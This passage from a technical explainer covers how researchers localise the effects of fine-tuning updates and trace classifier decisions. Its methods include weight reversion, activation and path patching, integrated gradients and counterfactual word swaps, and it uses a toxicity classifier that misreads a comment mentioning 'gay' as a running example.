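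We can see how much the groups overlap by adding up the recoveries from VO, QK and MLP. Depending on the setting, the sum is between 130% and 218% of the gain in accuracy, and between 84% and 112% of the gain in margin. We would expect roughly this if the groups' contributions to the margin added up, as in the made-up classifier, and the total was more than most images needed to be classified correctly. On this reading, the VO and MLP updates make separate contributions to the margin, and on the easier tasks either one is often enough for a correct classification. This description is only rough, because averages over thousands of images can hide departures from it.

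The two groups often correct the same images. Of the 674 charts the pretrained model got wrong, 532 were classified correctly both with VO alone and with MLP alone. The overlap was 81% on EuroSAT but only 25% on aircraft. In every setting, it was only 2 to 11 percentage points higher than two unrelated groups with the same success rates would produce. Liao and colleagues point out that some images are easier than others, which would produce an overlap even if the two groups worked in completely different ways.

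### Is there anything special about the chosen weights?

To check whether any sufficiently large piece of the update would recover most of the gain, Liao and colleagues kept only random subsets of it. Each subset had exactly as many weights per layer as the VO matrices, which is one sixth of the weights in the layer's matrices. They drew ten subsets in each setting.

| Setting | Loss recovery, VO weights | Average loss recovery, random weights |
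|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.745 | 0.555 |
| Flowers | 0.629 | 0.344 |
| EuroSAT | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Flowers, smaller model | 0.484 | 0.260 |

The VO weights did better than all ten random subsets in every setting. On aircraft, they reached an accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 40.4% for the best random subset. But a random sixth of the update recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement in loss, so a recovery of 0.5 means little unless we know what a random subset of the same size recovers.

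The QK matrices have the same number of weights as the VO matrices, and keeping only the QK updates did worse than keeping random weights in all five settings. So the type of matrix matters, and keeping a complete component is not an advantage in itself. The MLP matrices have four times as many weights as the VO matrices, which may explain some of the MLP matrices' higher recovery.

The random subsets match the VO updates in number of weights but not in norm. If fine-tuning changed the typical VO weight more than the typical MLP weight, the VO subset would contain a larger share of the total change, and some of its advantage would come from that larger share. A second set of random subsets, scaled to the same norm as the VO updates, would show whether this is the case.

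All five classifiers were also trained the same way, with the same learning rate and the same six blocks, and none uses LoRA. If a LoRA adapter were placed only on the attention matrices, there would be no MLP updates to compensate for removing the VO updates, so the VO updates might well be necessary.

### Describing an update in words

Reversion and retention show how much an update does, but not what it responds to or represents. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, developed a method called SITH that describes weights in words. It takes advantage of CLIP's shared space for images and texts:

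1. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), multiply the value and output matrices together, which gives a single matrix for what the head passes on.
2. Split this matrix by singular value decomposition.
3. Map each output direction into the shared space.
4. Approximate the direction as a sum of a few text vectors from a large dictionary, favouring phrases that are similar in meaning.

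The method, which doesn't need any images, described one direction in layer 22 as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Gentile and colleagues also used its descriptions to guide edits. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, they deleted the directions that seemed to describe backgrounds, and accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7%. Deleting the same number of random directions instead lowered it to 72.0%.

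SITH was also applied to weight updates. After fine-tuning on flowers, the strongest directions of the update matched phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". Across three datasets, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a language model judged most of the directions relevant to the task. A toxicity classifier has no ready-made space in which weights and phrases can be compared, so the method doesn't transfer to it directly.

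Liao and colleagues used a similar readout with a stricter test. They called a head readable if one of the two strongest output directions of its update met two conditions. The direction's approximation had to include a phrase from the task's subject when more than a thousand general phrases were also available, and the direction had to match such a phrase better than 99.9% of random directions do. On charts, 41 of 96 heads passed, but the matches were weak, with cosine similarities between 0.148 and 0.192 against a threshold of about 0.144.

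They then repeated the chart training with the same images and settings but gave the classes generic text labels instead of financial ones. The model still learned the task, with its training loss falling from 0.527 to 0.037, but the number of readable heads dropped from 41 to zero.

This is good evidence that the readout detects something real, since it doesn't find financial phrases in just any update trained on charts. But it also suggests that the phrases come from the labels rather than from visual features of the charts. Training pushes each image's vector toward the text vector of its class, so the update has to shift image vectors in that direction. A direction that reads as "double top" is evidence about the training targets, which are part of a training reason, but it provides little evidence about which lines in a chart led the model to answer "double top".

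### Removing the readable directions

If the readable directions carry what the model learned, removing them should lower its accuracy. Liao and colleagues first removed 56 readable directions from the fully fine-tuned chart model. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, while removing random directions in the same heads had almost no effect. However, for all six chart patterns they could test, removing the directions for a pattern did not hurt accuracy on that pattern in particular. The descriptions therefore failed to identify which decisions a direction affects, which is what an explanation in words most needs to do.

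The effect was larger when only the VO updates were kept. The table gives the share of the fine-tuning gain lost by removing the readable directions, minus the share lost by removing random directions.

| Setting | Extra loss of recovery | Met the majority criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.366 | No |
| Flowers | 0.081 | No |
| EuroSAT | 0.736 | Yes |
| Aircraft | 0.102 | No |
| Flowers, smaller model | 0.177 | No |

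The majority criterion required the removal to destroy at least half of what the VO updates had recovered, and at least twice as much as random removal did. Only EuroSAT met it, though charts came close.

Even these figures probably overstate the role of the updates. The edit removes everything the head writes in the chosen direction, including what comes from the pretrained weights. On charts, the head's full output along these directions was on average 28 times as strong as the update's part, so most of what the edit removed was there before fine-tuning. Random directions are also a weak control, since a head probably writes much less along a random direction than along one of its update's strongest directions. A LoRA adapter on a single matrix would allow a cleaner test, because an engineer can subtract one singular direction of ΔW and leave W₀ unchanged.

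### Keeping and removing updates in language models

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 text classification tasks and searched for a tiny set of fine-tuned weights to copy into the pretrained model. Copying fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the total, kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Choosing the weights that had changed most worked much worse when the set was this small.

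The 95% is a share of the full model's accuracy, not of its improvement over guessing, which makes the result look better than it is. On QNLI, a two-class task about whether a sentence answers a question, the transplant scored 84.7% and the full model 88.0%. The transplant therefore reached 96% of the full model's accuracy but only 91% of its improvement over guessing.

The search also used the task's training loss to choose the weights, so it was itself a kind of training. The resulting model was better calibrated than the original (its confidence matched its accuracy more closely) and disagreed with it on about 11% of QNLI examples, so it may have found a new way to do the task. When the optimiser was AdamW, a very common choice, no such tiny set of weights worked unless the training also penalised changes to the weights.

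There is less evidence for LoRA. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a language model that ranks documents by relevance. Leaving out the adapters in layers 10 to 18 reduced performance the most, and keeping adapters there recovered more than half of the gain from fine-tuning, though the MLP adapters stayed on in these tests. Adapters in other regions helped when kept but made little difference when left out, which the paper interprets as redundancy.

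*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports a more uneven result for a model trained to reason. The model did worse without its attention adapters but still beat the original model. Removing the MLP adapters instead dropped it below the original on one of three benchmarks, so the attention adapters alone have a negative recovery there, presumably because training had adjusted them to work alongside the MLP adapters.

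Engineers may be able to predict which LoRA updates will raise the loss most when removed. *RSRA* (2026) ranks the parts of a model before fine-tuning by how sensitive the model's internal representations are to each part. On all six tasks tested, removing the trained updates from the top 10% of parts raised the loss more than removing those from the middle or bottom 10%.

### Networks that compensate for a removal

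In the cases so far, the updates overlapped because several of them already pushed toward the same answer before any was removed. A network's other parts can also change what they do in response to a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance for the model's preferred answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit by itself. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer's output is replaced by its output from another prompt and the later layers react. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend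 on it.

Later layers partly compensated for the loss. A later attention layer sometimes added more to the answer's logit than before, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Suppose the film comment's toxic margin is 1.3 with layer 9's update in place, and the update directly adds 2 points to it. If later layers did not react, reverting the update would lower the margin to −0.7 and the comment would stay up. If they restored 70% of the loss, the margin would fall only to 0.7 and the site would still remove the comment. The engineer would then record a null result, even though the update supplied more than the whole margin.

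Mueller classes this as preemption. In his example, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have hit it a moment later. Removing the active cause has a visible effect only if the backup does not fully compensate. Removing the backup has an effect only once the active cause is gone. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was usually incomplete, so a reversion test that measures margins should still detect some effect.

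Self-repair doesn't require dedicated backup parts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the language model GPT-2 Small on a task where it has to name the right person. After the researchers removed three attention heads that copy the right name, two heads that normally make that name less likely accounted for 39% of the repair, because they suppressed the name less when there was less copying to counteract.

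In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary runs. In five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer just added, and it undoes more when the previous layer adds more. Removing an update therefore also removes some of the opposition to it. This can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but is one of the two families without this pattern.

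These studies removed parts of language models, not fine-tuning updates. Reverting an update probably disrupts a model less, because the original weights still function, so classifiers may compensate less. Liao and colleagues didn't measure compensation, so it is unclear how much later layers adjusting explains why reverting VO did little harm. An engineer can find out by comparing each later layer's contribution to the margin before and after the reversion, or by patching activations to hold those layers fixed.

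### From a test set to one decision

Necessity cost and recovery are usually averages over a test set, so opposite changes on individual examples can cancel out. The necessity cost of reverting the VO updates on charts was exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.008. The interval comes from resampling the images, and it would have no width if every image had kept its result. Reverting VO must therefore have changed some images from right to wrong and equally many from wrong to right, probably around ten of the 780 in total.

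The same two updates can also play different roles for different inputs. The table shows the effect of updates 2 and 3 from the made-up classifier, which add 0.8 and 0.7 to the margin, on three inputs with different margins before fine-tuning. Update 1 adds nothing, so keeping only update 2 has the same result as reverting update 3.

| Margin before fine-tuning | Update 2 only | Update 3 only | Both | What the decision for A needs |
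|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Either update |
| −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.75 | Update 2 |
| −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Both updates |

If A is the correct class for all three decisions, update 2 has a recovery of 67%, and removing it lowers accuracy by 67 points. Neither number describes any single decision. Update 2 is sufficient but unnecessary for the first, necessary and sufficient for the second, and necessary but insufficient for the third.

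For the film comment, the engineer should therefore run both tests and record four toxic margins: with no updates, with all updates, with only layer 9's update, and with all updates except layer 9's. If the margin is positive with only layer 9's update, that update is enough for the comment's removal. If the margin is negative with all updates except layer 9's, the removal depended on layer 9's update. The engineer can also calculate a recovery for the single comment, but the number becomes meaningless if fine-tuning barely changed the margin, because the formula then divides by almost zero.

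## Patching activations to trace a decision

Reverting layer 9's update shows whether the film comment's removal depended on that update, but not how the update affected the verdict. Layer 9 may have changed the vector for "gay", a later attention layer may have copied the change to the last token, and an MLP block may have turned it into a higher toxic score. Activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another run, can test each step.

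### Adapter on, adapter off, one activation swapped

For a classifier with a LoRA adapter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the comment with the adapter on, and record the margin and the activations.
2. Run it on the same comment with the adapter off, keeping the trained head, and record them again.
3. Turn the adapter back on and repeat the run, but overwrite one activation with its adapter-off value. Everything after that point runs as usual.
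4. Compare the new margin with the first two.

Suppose the toxic margin is 1.3 with the adapter on and −0.9 with it off, so the adapter adds 2.2 points. In the adapter-on run, the engineer replaces the output of layer 12's MLP block with its adapter-off output, and the margin falls to 0.2. Half of the adapter's effect therefore depends on the change in that output. The engineer can also do the reverse, inserting the adapter-on output into the adapter-off run. If the margin then rises only to −0.3, the changed output adds 0.6 points on its own. The two directions correspond to reversion and retention, and their results can disagree for the same reasons, including later layers that compensate for a removal.

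Patching activations at layer 12's MLP block can show an effect even if that block has no adapter. Patching therefore tests whether an effect passes through a component. Testing whether the effect comes from the component's weights requires reverting them.

The effect of a patch depends on whether the engineer swaps one block's output or the whole hidden state. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps a layer's hidden states between a base model and a preference-tuned one, then measures the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a rejected one. If the two responses are single verdict tokens, this difference is exactly the margin between them. But a hidden state contains everything that earlier layers added, so swapping all of it just before the head reproduces the other model's verdict, whichever layers produced it. The engineer should therefore look for layers where the effect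 of the swap jumps, not for the layer where it is largest.

Patching can also separate what a model computes at the words of a comment from what it computes at the position where it gives its answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used three models and 12 tasks to test swapping the stored keys and values, through which later tokens attend to earlier ones, between LoRA-tuned models and their base models. Habits such as answering in German mostly moved with the keys and values: the base model picked up the habit when it used the tuned model's, and the tuned model lost it when it used the base model's. Skills such as turning a request into a labelled tree mostly stayed with the model writing the answer.

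For the habits, much of the effect came from a few tokens, such as chat-template markers, that were the same in every training example. None of the tasks was plain classification, but if a classifier has a similar effect in the fixed instructions around the film comment, an engineer who patches only the comment's words could miss it. The location may also depend on how the model was trained, because Loos and Eberle found that tuned models relied less on their stored vectors after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates.

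### Two models or two comments

The more common kind of patching keeps the model fixed and changes the input. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this on a task where a model must infer a labelling rule from examples. It relabels the examples by a different rule but keeps their features, so the two inputs differ only in their labels. It then restores activations from the original run one at a time to see which bring back the original answer.

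For the film comment, a suitable second input is "As a tall man I found this film idiotic", if both versions have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Suppose the toxic margins are as follows.

| | "gay" | "tall" | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Adapter off | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

Patching between the adapter-on and adapter-off runs on the original comment finds the activations that carry what fine-tuning changed. It can't show which word those activations respond to, a limit it shares with switching off a whole update. Patching between the two comments with the adapter on finds the activations that carry the difference between "gay" and "tall", but it can't show whether fine-tuning introduced that difference, because the pretrained model may already have treated the words differently.

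The engineer probably wants to trace the 1.4 points by which fine-tuning increased the word's effect. Tracing it requires all four runs. An activation is a good candidate if swapping it between the two comments changes the margin a lot with the adapter on and very little with it off.

### Following one path

Overwriting a block's output affects every later part of the network that uses it. Path patching restricts the change to a single route. To test whether layer 9's attention block affects the verdict through layer 12's MLP block, the engineer can proceed as follows:

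1. With the adapter on, replace layer 9's attention output with its adapter-off value, and hold all the other blocks before layer 12's MLP at their adapter-on outputs.
2. Record what layer 12's MLP block produces from this altered input.
3. Start a fresh adapter-on run, overwrite only that MLP block's output with the recorded one, and let the later layers respond.

The change in margin is the effect of the direct route from the first block to the second. If the change is small, layer 9 may still affect the margin through other routes. Testing every route takes a lot of compute, because a network with 32 layers has 64 attention and MLP blocks, which form 2,016 pairs, not counting longer routes.

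### Dividing the margin change among the updates

Attribution patching estimates many patches at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the margin with respect to that activation, so the engineer needs only the recorded runs and one backward pass. The estimate is good if the margin responds almost linearly to the change, but it often doesn't when the change comes from a whole adapter.

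Integrated gradients handle curvature better by turning the adapter on gradually. The engineer multiplies all adapter outputs by a strength β, raises β from 0 to 1, and recomputes the gradient at each step. The share of update s is

share(s) = ∫₀¹ δₛ(β) · gₛ(β) dβ,

where δₛ(β) is the update's output before multiplication by β, and gₛ(β) is the gradient of the margin with respect to the scaled output that enters the network. With enough steps, the shares add up to the margin with the adapter on minus the margin with it off.

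In the made-up classifier with classes A and B, update 1 adds (0, 6, 0) to the final vector and update 2 adds (0.8, 0, 0). The margin for A is the first coordinate, so its gradient is always (1, 0, 0). Update 1 correctly gets a share of 0, even though it adds a much larger vector, and update 2 gets +0.8, which is the full change in the margin from −0.5 to 0.3.

The answer is less obvious when the classifier divides the final vector by its length. The margin then rises from −0.45 to 0.04.

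| Method | Update 1 | Update 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient, adapter off | 2.15 | 0.57 | 2.72 |
| One gradient, adapter on | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

Integrated gradients give the correct total change in the margin and split it almost equally between the two updates. Yet switching off update 1 alone would raise the final margin from 0.04 to 0.29. Update 1's credit comes from the early part of the path, where the margin is still negative and lengthening the vector brings it closer to zero. Once the margin is positive, the same lengthening reduces it. Update 1's share is its average effect as both updates grow together, so it doesn't predict the effect of removing update 1 alone.

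*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) applied this method to adapters for Qwen3-32B that chose between options A and B. It divided up the KL divergence rather than the margin. The KL divergence measures how far the next-token probabilities are from those of the fully adapted model, so a component can score well by bringing them closer, whichever option that favours. Dividing up the margin would be better for explaining a single verdict.

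The number of steps also matters in practice. Atkinson and colleagues used the scores to compare how models make decisions with how they report on them. The difference they measured between two groups of models was 0.06 with one step, 0.10 with two or three, and 0.31 with four, before settling at 0.26 with seven. An engineer can detect too few steps by adding up the shares and checking whether the sum is far from the actual change in margin.

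### Effects in blocks whose weights never changed

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, report a large gap between where fine-tuning changes weights and where its effect shows up. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with 24 layers, on four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. The adapters were only on the query, key and value matrices, so all the MLP weights kept their pretrained values. Zuo and colleagues then intervened on each attention and MLP block and calculated

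S = |p(adapted model) − p(adapted model with the block ablated)|,

where p is the probability of the token that the adapted model ranked first. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total and attention blocks for 41.6%. The MLP share was between 57.3% and 59.5% on every dataset.

If this measures the effect of fine-tuning, most of that effect passes through the MLP blocks, which fine-tuning did not change. This is quite possible, because the attention updates change the vectors that the MLP blocks receive. A map of update norms would show zero for every MLP block, so it would not reveal their role.

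The score ignores sign, so a block that raises the token's probability on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half scores the same as one that always raises it. Because the score is based on probability, it also gives equal changes in margin unequal weight. With two classes, a fall in margin from 6 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 2 percentage points, while an equal fall from 1.3 to −0.7 lowers it by 45. Inputs the model was unsure about therefore dominate the average.

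The most serious problem is that ablating a block removes its pretrained computation along with anything fine-tuning changed. A block could therefore score highly just because the pretrained model already relied on it. When Zuo and colleagues zeroed blocks in the base model, the scores for the 24 layers correlated with those from the adapted models at 0.935 to 0.975. This suggests that the scores mostly measure how much the pretrained model relies on each layer, though they treat the correlation as an advantage because it lets developers choose layers before training.

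In a better test, described in an appendix, the researchers left the adapter on and replaced one block's output with its output from an adapter-off run. This keeps the block's pretrained computation and removes only the change due to the adapter, which largely answers the objection about pretrained computation. The MLP blocks still had the larger share on three of the four datasets, between 62.4% and 63.8% at rank 8 and almost the same at rank 16.

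The replacement test doesn't make the 58.4% figure more credible. The appendix also lists a "no-LoRA reference" of 56.2% to 60.0% without defining it. It can't come from the replacement test, because without an adapter the replaced output would equal the original and every effect would be zero. It presumably comes from ablating blocks in the base model. If so, a model that had never been fine-tuned would give nearly the same MLP share as the headline result, and the difference of 4 to 6 points between the reference and the replacement test would be a comparison of two different interventions.

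The replacement test also measures each block's effect separately, so the shares are not parts of a single total. If an attention update affects the verdict only through a later MLP block, replacing either block's output removes the whole effect, and the test attributes the full effect to each block. The evidence supports the claim that unchanged MLP blocks carry much of LoRA's effect in this small model, but the exact percentage means little.

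In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study both where a signal starts and how it travels through a model. They copy one component's fine-tuned weights into the base model, copy its fine-tuned activation in a separate test, and compare the results on the same input. In models trained to follow instructions, the weight test pointed to components in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on the signal. A component with a large activation effect and a small weight effect is probably passing on a change that began elsewhere.

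Their weight test is also incomplete. For each attention head, Sun and colleagues copy only the query and output matrices, leaving out the key and value matrices because some models share them between heads. When Zuo and colleagues disabled the adapters on one type of matrix at a time, the value adapters had the largest effect, about 46% of the attention total, compared with about 27% each for queries and keys. The weight test could therefore miss an important source by leaving out the value matrices.

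### Hybrids that behave like neither model

A patched run combines activations that may never occur together in normal use. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test score of 0.43 for the base version of the language model Apertus and −0.04 for its fine-tuned version. Replacing the base model's layer-12 states with the fine-tuned model's, at the positions after the text, lowered the score to −0.48. This drop of 0.91 is almost twice the difference between the two models, so at least part of it came from combining their activations.

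When Loos and Eberle ran models tuned to produce labelled trees on the base model's stored vectors throughout, 17% to 41% of the outputs were incoherent loops. Most of their other patches left the text coherent. A classifier with a head always returns a label, so this kind of damage would look like an ordinary change in the margin.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) checks whether a patch produces the result expected from the donor run or just makes the model worse. For the film comment, an engineer could patch in the same activation from several other comments, some more toxic and some less. If the activation carries information about toxicity, the margin should rise with the more toxic donors and fall with the less toxic ones. If it falls with every donor, the patch is probably just disrupting the classifier.

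The choice of donor also determines what an effect means. Replacing layer 12's output with zeros removes everything the block does. Replacing it with its adapter-off value removes what fine-tuning changed, and replacing it with its value from the "tall" comment removes the response to one word. The three tests can rank the same blocks differently without any being wrong, so the engineer should choose a donor that fits the question and report it with the result.

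### Directions that work only when someone patches them

Researchers often patch only one direction or a small subspace of an activation, hoping to isolate a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that the results can be misleading, because the patch may change the output by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use.

For example, suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for comments that contain "gay" and −1 for comments that don't, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would raise the toxic margin, but it is 0 for every comment. Comments with the word therefore have activation (1, 0), comments without it have (−1, 0), and the component plays no part in the classifier's treatment of the word.

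The engineer patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from a comment with "gay" into one without it. The diagonal coordinate goes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, and the activation becomes (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and raises the margin, so the engineer may conclude that the diagonal represents "gay". Patching the whole activation would reveal the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the margin unchanged.

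Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion also covers some reasonable explanations, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Their objection to the definition is reasonable, since networks can spread one useful variable over several coordinates, some of which appear to do nothing on their own. But their reply doesn't remove the risk in the example above, so a direction found by searching for the largest effect still needs to be tested on new comments and compared with patching the whole activation.

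Even without an illusion, the choice of subspace can determine the result. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied parts of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model, which had an accuracy of 36.3%. Copying the coordinates in what the paper calls the Fourier plane raised accuracy only to 37.3%, while copying a different low-dimensional part raised it to 73.0%. The second part came from the directions in which the two models' activations differed most, so its larger effect isn't surprising. Someone who tested only the first subspace could have concluded that the patched layer hardly mattered.

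### Finding a layer and fixing it

Tracing a bad verdict to a layer may not show an engineer which layer to repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that, for facts stored in language models, patching results were essentially no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit to replace one fact with another. The choice of layer predicted editing success far better than the patching results did. In one variant of the editing task, patching results were related to success, but only weakly.

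A common reply is that patching finds where information passes in the existing network, while an edit only has to produce a new output, which it can do by overriding that information somewhere else. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit may succeed by activating a dormant direction like the one in the example above. On this view, the patching result can be right about the original decision without helping with the repair.

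Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, found a sharper conflict in models that failed on mathematics problems with typing errors and similar noise. They compared three measurements for each layer:

- How much the noise changed the layer's hidden state.
- How often restoring the clean hidden state there corrected the answer.
- How much a LoRA adapter in that part of the network improved accuracy on noisy problems.

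The first two measurements had strong negative correlations, from −0.72 to −0.88, on the two models where patching worked reliably. Restoring early layers helped most, although the noise often had its largest effect in other layers. The test itself probably produces part of this pattern, since restoring an early state gives many later layers a clean input. Neighbouring layers also behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

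On every model that gave a usable comparison, adapters in the early layers that patching had identified reduced accuracy the most. Labiosa and colleagues found that early adapters also changed the hidden states for clean problems in all later layers, and they attribute the loss of accuracy to this disruption. The effect was in the same direction but much weaker on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that the damage builds up as a model writes a long answer, so a toxicity classifier that returns one label may lose little accuracy.

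The researchers also tested whether statistics of the frozen model could predict good places for an adapter. They used the size of the loss gradient for the query and value weights, and a measure of how evenly those weights' singular values were spread. On the first three models, the absolute correlations with adapter effectiveness were between 0.54 and 0.75. The researchers then used the statistics to predict the best layers in two new models. For Qwen2.5-7B they predicted layers 8 to 11, but these were the worst choice and lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. For Gemma-2-9B they predicted layers 24 to 29, but no location they finished testing made much difference. These statistics describe the original weights and not ΔW, so the failure doesn't directly count against update norms, but it does show that a correlation found on three models may not hold on another.

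Other work has used localisation more successfully. Zuo and colleagues ranked the layers of the base model by ablation and trained adapters only on the top-ranked ones. Using the top 12 of 36 layers gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.3, compared with 16.4 for random layers and 14.1 for the first 12. The advantage didn't hold for every number of layers, since choosing the first 28 worked better than choosing the 28 ranked highest. Zuo and colleagues wanted to learn a task efficiently, whereas Labiosa and colleagues wanted to repair one kind of failure without harming anything else.

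*From Behavior to Geometry* (Wang, He and Ling, 2026) is the closest of these studies to text classification. Its models had to decide which sense of a word a sentence uses, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or a business. Wang and colleagues report that LoRA created new directions for telling senses apart, mainly in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter for the task. They link these directions to LoRA's better performance within a domain and its poor transfer to others. A similar result for the toxicity classifier would mean that fine-tuning had created a new distinction between comments, not just strengthened one the pretrained model already made.

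Wang and colleagues then concentrated the adapter's capacity in the layers they had identified, and performance improved both within and across domains. But they also encouraged more varied use of the adapter's rank and adjusted the training on answer tokens, so the improvement could have come from any of the three changes. To test whether the choice of layers mattered, someone would have to keep the other two changes but place the extra capacity in randomly chosen layers. The engineer with the film comment needs a similar control. After retraining layer 12 to stop it from raising the toxic score, she should retrain another layer in the same way, and compare how many friendly comments each version still removes and how many real insults it lets through.

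## Testing whether a classifier relies on a shortcut

The man who wrote the film comment wants to know the input reason, the word that got his comment removed. The most direct way to find it is to change only one word and see whether the decision changes. This is a counterfactual input test, and it doesn't require the weights.

Suppose the engineer tries both words, replacing "gay" with "tall" and "idiotic" with "slow". The table gives the toxic margin of each version.

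| | "gay" | "tall" |
|---|---|---|
| "idiotic" | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| "slow" | 0.4 | −1.1 |

Replacing "gay" with "tall" lowers the margin by 1.5, and the comment stays up. Replacing "idiotic" with "slow" lowers it by only 0.9, and the site still removes the comment, even though it no longer insults anything. The classifier responds to both words, but only "gay" is enough on its own to get the comment removed. Saying that you are gay doesn't make a comment toxic, so the classifier is relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define the class.

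*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example, a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The paper cites earlier work by Dixon and colleagues, who linked such errors to training data in which words like "gay" were relatively common in toxic comments. Swapping one word for the other could not, on its own, have established this link to the training data.

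Garg and colleagues score a whole classifier by swapping identity terms from a list of 50 and averaging the absolute change in the predicted probability. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in the film comment lowers the predicted probability that it is toxic from 79% to 45%.

### What makes an edit fair

A score that changes when a group term is swapped reveals a shortcut only if both versions of the comment deserve the same label. Garg and colleagues contrast "That's so gay" with "That's so straight". People use the first as an insult and hardly ever use the second that way, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues expect such pairs to be rarer among friendly comments, because most swaps leave the comment friendly, so they measure friendly and toxic comments separately. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) handles the problem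 by considering whether the group terms are interchangeable in each sentence.

The choice of replacement also determines what the test can find. Swapping "gay" for "straight" shows whether the classifier treats the two groups differently. If it penalised every mention of sexual orientation equally, that swap would change nothing, while replacing "gay" with "tall" would still lower the margin. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a possible case of this in Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Substituting the identity term lowered the score by an average of 0.15 in seven comments that mentioned transgender people, but by only 0.04 in ten that mentioned Judaism. The paper suggests that the classifier may treat all references to religion as similarly toxic, though seventeen comments are too few to establish this.

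### When the decision stays the same

An unchanged decision is weaker evidence than a changed one. If the film comment had contained three more insults, its margin might have been 4.0 with "gay" and 2.5 with "tall". The site would have removed both versions even though the word affected the margin as much as before. The engineer should therefore record margins here too, and change both words together in case either alone is enough for removal.

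The edit may also be too weak. Across all topics in the Perspective test, substituting a term lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.15 for rewrites by a language model and 0.17 for edits that deleted the reference. The larger drops aren't necessarily more accurate, because a rewrite also changes other parts of the comment, which may account for some of the drop. But someone who tried only substitutions could easily have underestimated the problem.

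A classifier can even be built in a way that guarantees it passes every swap. Garg and colleagues tested a remedy they call blindness, which replaces all listed identity words with the same placeholder before the text reaches the classifier, so swapping one listed word for another can't change the score. The classifier may still penalise a man who writes "my husband and I found this film idiotic", because it can pick up the same information from words that aren't on the list.

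### The group gap

Swaps test single comments. To see how much a shortcut costs overall, researchers often compare accuracy on two groups of examples. In the majority group the shortcut points to the right label, as it does for most of the training data, and in the minority group it points to the wrong one. The group gap is

gap = accuracy on the majority group − accuracy on the minority group.

Suppose a test set has equally many comments of four kinds.

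| Comment | Contains "gay" | Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Yes | Majority | 96% |
| Friendly | No | Majority | 94% |
| Toxic | No | Minority | 84% |
| Friendly | Yes | Minority | 70% |

Accuracy averages 95% in the majority group and 77% in the minority group, a gap of 18 percentage points. Comparing comments with and without "gay" would give 83% and 89%, a gap of only 6 points. This gap is smaller because the shortcut makes the classifier wrong more often on friendly comments with the word but right more often on toxic ones, and the two effects partly cancel.

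A gap is an association, so it doesn't prove that the word caused the errors. Friendly comments that mention being gay may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as because they quote the abuse they complain about. A small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Garg and colleagues point out that if two identity terms appear in entirely different contexts, a classifier can label every comment in the data correctly and still change a comment's label when one term replaces the other.

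### Cutting away the smaller directions

Input tests can establish that a classifier uses a shortcut, but not whether its response to the shortcut occupies a separate part of the weight update. Sun and Troitskii (2026) tested this in *Shortcuts in the Tail* by removing the update's smaller singular directions. If a direction's size indicated its importance, removing these would be expected to have little effect.

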